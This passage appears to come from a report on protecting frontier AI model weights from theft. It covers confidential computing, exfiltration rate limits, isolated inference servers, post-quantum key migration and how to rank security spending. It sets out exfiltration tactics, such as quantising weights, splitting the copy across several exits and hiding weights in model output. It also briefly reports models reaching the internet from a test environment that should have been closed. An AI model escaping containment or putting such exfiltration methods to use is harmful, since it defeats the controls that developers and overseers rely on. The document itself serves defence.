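Confidential computing protects the weights while the model is running. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly on its importance, but RAND sets demanding conditions. The key that encrypts the weights must never leave the protected area, and only audited code that outputs nothing except the model's answers may run there. The hardware must also resist physical attack. AI chips in 2024 did not, and attacks using cheap interposer boards in 2025 showed that the processors beside them didn't either. For now, the technology protects better against a cloud administrator working through software than against someone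 with physical access to the hardware.

Hardware that proves what software it is running is useful to a developer that depends on other companies' data centres, even if the proof isn't perfect. The security standard in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) promises strong protection against corporate espionage teams. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that this must include any such teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and that Anthropic probably falls short. Anthropic requires partners that run its models to have equivalent controls, including protection against their own insiders. A partner's promise to control its staff is hard to check from outside, but the developer can check the hardware's proof for itself.

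### How much time do limits on outgoing data buy?

Limiting the speed of outgoing connections slows the theft of weights, but the developer still has to notice the theft before the copy is finished. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes and the developer limits the outgoing connection to one megabyte a second. Copying the whole file would take about 23 days. The thief who took METR's key used it for three weeks. In that time, a thief copying these weights would have 1.8 terabytes, or about nine-tenths of the file.

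The thief can also shorten the copying time by reducing each weight from 16 bits to 4, as hobbyists did with LLaMA, or by taking only part of the model. Many large models contain specialised parts and use only some of them for each word, so RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might be dangerous on their own. If the developer keeps copies in five places, each with its own limit of one megabyte a second, the thief can take a different fifth of the weights from each at the same time.

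| What the thief takes | Size | Through one exit | Through five exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights, 16 bits each | 2 terabytes | 23 days | 4.6 days |
| All the weights, 4 bits each | 500 gigabytes | 5.8 days | 28 hours |
| A quarter of the weights, 4 bits each | 125 gigabytes | 35 hours | 7 hours |

The last row is a pessimistic case, because a quarter of a model may be useless. But a developer that plans on having 23 days may have only one working day.

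Someone inside the building can steal the weights without using the network. They could copy all two terabytes in 33 minutes to a portable drive that writes one gigabyte a second, then carry it out in a pocket. To prevent this, RAND's SL4 bans digital devices near the machines and requires their USB ports to be removed or glued shut. At SL5, several people must approve anything that leaves, and the storage used to carry it may hold no more than a hundredth of the weights.

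RAND's suggested limit at SL3, under 1 percent of the size of the weights per year, is much tighter than one megabyte a second. For a two-terabyte file it comes to about 630 bytes a second, and even the 125-gigabyte portion would take more than six years. SL4 allows perhaps 5 percent a year, so the same portion would take 15 months, and it enforces the limit in hardware, for instance with cables that can't carry more. The SL4 limit covers all connections together, so a second exit from the same protected site doesn't help the thief, though a copy of the weights at another site still would.

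Limits this tight work better for weights in storage than for a model that serves the public. A model that writes a million tokens a second for its customers sends out roughly four megabytes of text a second, and an intruder who controls the inference servers could try to hide pieces of the weights in that text. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of security and safety goals, Anthropic says it has built a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. The prototype is meant to detect tampering, but a check like that could also make hidden data easier to spot.

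There is little direct evidence that limits on outgoing data prevent theft. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits would seriously harm legitimate work. Anthropic describes its own limits as more experimental than its other controls. The benefit it reports so far is that setting them forced it to find out what data was leaving its systems, which has also helped it detect intruders.

### Isolated inference servers

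An isolated inference server runs the model and as little else as possible. At SL4, RAND would let requests reach it only through simple hardware that can't run other programs. An intruder who took over the company's website, or a tampered package like LiteLLM's, would then be on a different machine from the weights. A properly isolated server would also hold no credentials for other systems, unlike Hugging Face's node, where the agents found some.

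In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype isolated environments, though without comparable physical security, to measure how much isolation would slow its staff. It also planned to put some inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". Inference servers only answer requests, so they are easier to isolate than researchers, who need to try new things every day.

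Isolation also has to be tested continually. After its models reached the internet from a test environment that should have been closed, Anthropic blamed the incidents partly on "a failure of operational security". RAND recommends having a program inside the protected area repeatedly try to contact a computer outside. If it succeeds, the isolation has failed and someone gets an alert. Such a program would probably have exposed the fault in the first of the 141,006 test runs.

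### Replacing an algorithm means replacing its keys

The December 2026 findings are secret, so a company can't look up which of its algorithms to replace, but it can list the ones it uses. MeriTalk reports that when the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, it instructed them to list every public-key algorithm, digital signature and firmware check they depend on. An AI developer would also need to record, for each entry, who owns the key, which programs rely on it and whether anyone can change it without buying new hardware.

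The next step is to make cryptographic algorithms replaceable. A well-designed program calls a shared library to sign data without specifying an algorithm. The library labels each signature with the algorithm it used, and engineers can change the algorithm in one place. The program that checks the signature must still keep its own list of acceptable algorithms, because otherwise an attacker could label a forgery with the weakest algorithm available.

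Replacing a signature algorithm also requires spare hardware capacity. A P-256 signature takes up 64 bytes, while the smallest ML-DSA signature takes up 2,420, so a small chip designed for the old size may not have room for the new one. The NSA therefore wants equipment with enough memory and processing power for future changes, and warns that buying the wrong equipment now may mean paying to replace it.

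Moving to a new algorithm is mostly a matter of key handling. An elliptic-curve key can't be converted into a lattice key, so the company has to make and distribute a new one for every use. For a key that signs login tokens, the steps are roughly these:

1. Generate a new key pair with the new algorithm.
2. Publish the new public key beside the old one, so that programs can check both kinds of token.
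3. Start signing with the new private key.
4. Wait until every token signed with the old key has expired.
5. Remove the old public key from every program that trusts it.

OpenAI gives customers similar advice for ordinary key changes. Its servers may keep a copy of a customer's public keys for ten minutes, so a change may not take effect everywhere at once. Until the last step is complete, someone who can break the old algorithm can still forge tokens, however good the new algorithm is. Microsoft failed to take that step with its old consumer signing key, so the key still worked for Storm-0558.

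Securing a connection with new encryption doesn't protect secrets already sent over it. An API key doesn't need a new algorithm, but someone may have recorded it in transit, so the customer should replace it once the connection is safe. If the data key for a weight file was sent the same way, the developer should make a new one and encrypt the whole file again.

Short-lived tokens make this migration more urgent, because the signed statement that a program exchanges for a token depends on public-key cryptography. Anyone who could break the identity provider's signature method could forge a statement for any program that the customer's rules accept. Short-lived tokens are still worth using for most customers, because stored keys leak every day and nobody is known to have broken such a signature method in use. But customers should ask when their identity provider plans to migrate.

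### Basic hygiene first, or defences against states now?

Security specialists disagree about how to divide money and staff between these measures. Some argue that developers should get ordinary measures right before they pay for exotic ones. RAND generally advises organisations to finish one security level before starting the next, because the cost rises steeply.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic postponed the deadline for its isolation prototype from May to September so that it could concentrate on a long list of ordinary security improvements. It explained that security is "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link". It aims to complete most of the list by July 2027.

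Routine security measures are harder to carry out than they sound. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (February 2026) listed security tests and audits at least once a year, regular reviews of who had access, and automatic follow-up of alerts, but METR's key was stolen a month later.

The other view is that developers must start building defences against states before these seem necessary, because the work takes so long. Thiergart said in May 2025 that reaching SL5 would require rebuilding infrastructure on a huge scale within one to two years, and that the industry was "probably about three years late". The group she co-leads has around 40 members and wants American developers to have the option of SL5 within three years. She relied partly on a forecast that AI might reach human level in under two years, so the case for hurrying is weaker if that forecast was too early.

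Thiergart doesn't think developers can simply copy the methods of intelligence agencies. She said that government security clearances take too long and that many of the developers' staff aren't US citizens. She thought strict compartmentalisation would reduce productivity too much, and she left open whether a developer at SL5 could serve customers at all.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. RAND makes an exception to its advice for developers who need to reach several levels within a few years, who should begin the slowest measures early, alongside the basic ones. A developer can shorten the life of its tokens this month, but it can't quickly redesign a data centre or add memory encryption to chips it has already bought. It has to make those decisions with the attackers of several years from now in mind. But it shouldn't take staff away from basic work on credentials to do so,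 because an isolated network is little use if an intruder can log in as someone allowed to copy the weights.

The right order also depends on what there is to steal and who wants it:

| Asset | Most likely attacker | What to do first | Are defences against states worth the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer's API key for public models | Criminals who want free use | Spending cap, short-lived tokens | No |
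| A tester's access to unreleased models | Criminals, perhaps states | Separate credentials, narrow permissions | Some, with the developer's help |
| A key that signs login tokens for many customers | States | Hardware module, automatic replacement | Yes |
| Weights the developer will soon release or replace | Criminals, rivals, customers' staff | Fewer copies, a second approver | Rarely |
| Weights of a leading closed model | States, insiders | Basic credential measures, fewer people with access | Yes, starting with the slowest to build |

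A small company that uses an AI service gains almost nothing from guarding against spies in a data centre. It should instead take an afternoon to set a spending cap and remove keys from its code. The developer of a leading model could suffer a much larger and permanent loss, part of which would fall on people outside the company. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore tend to spend too little on security. Thiergart suggested that governments could make up some of the difference by offering cheaper electricity, or exemptions from building regulations, to developers that reach a given security level.
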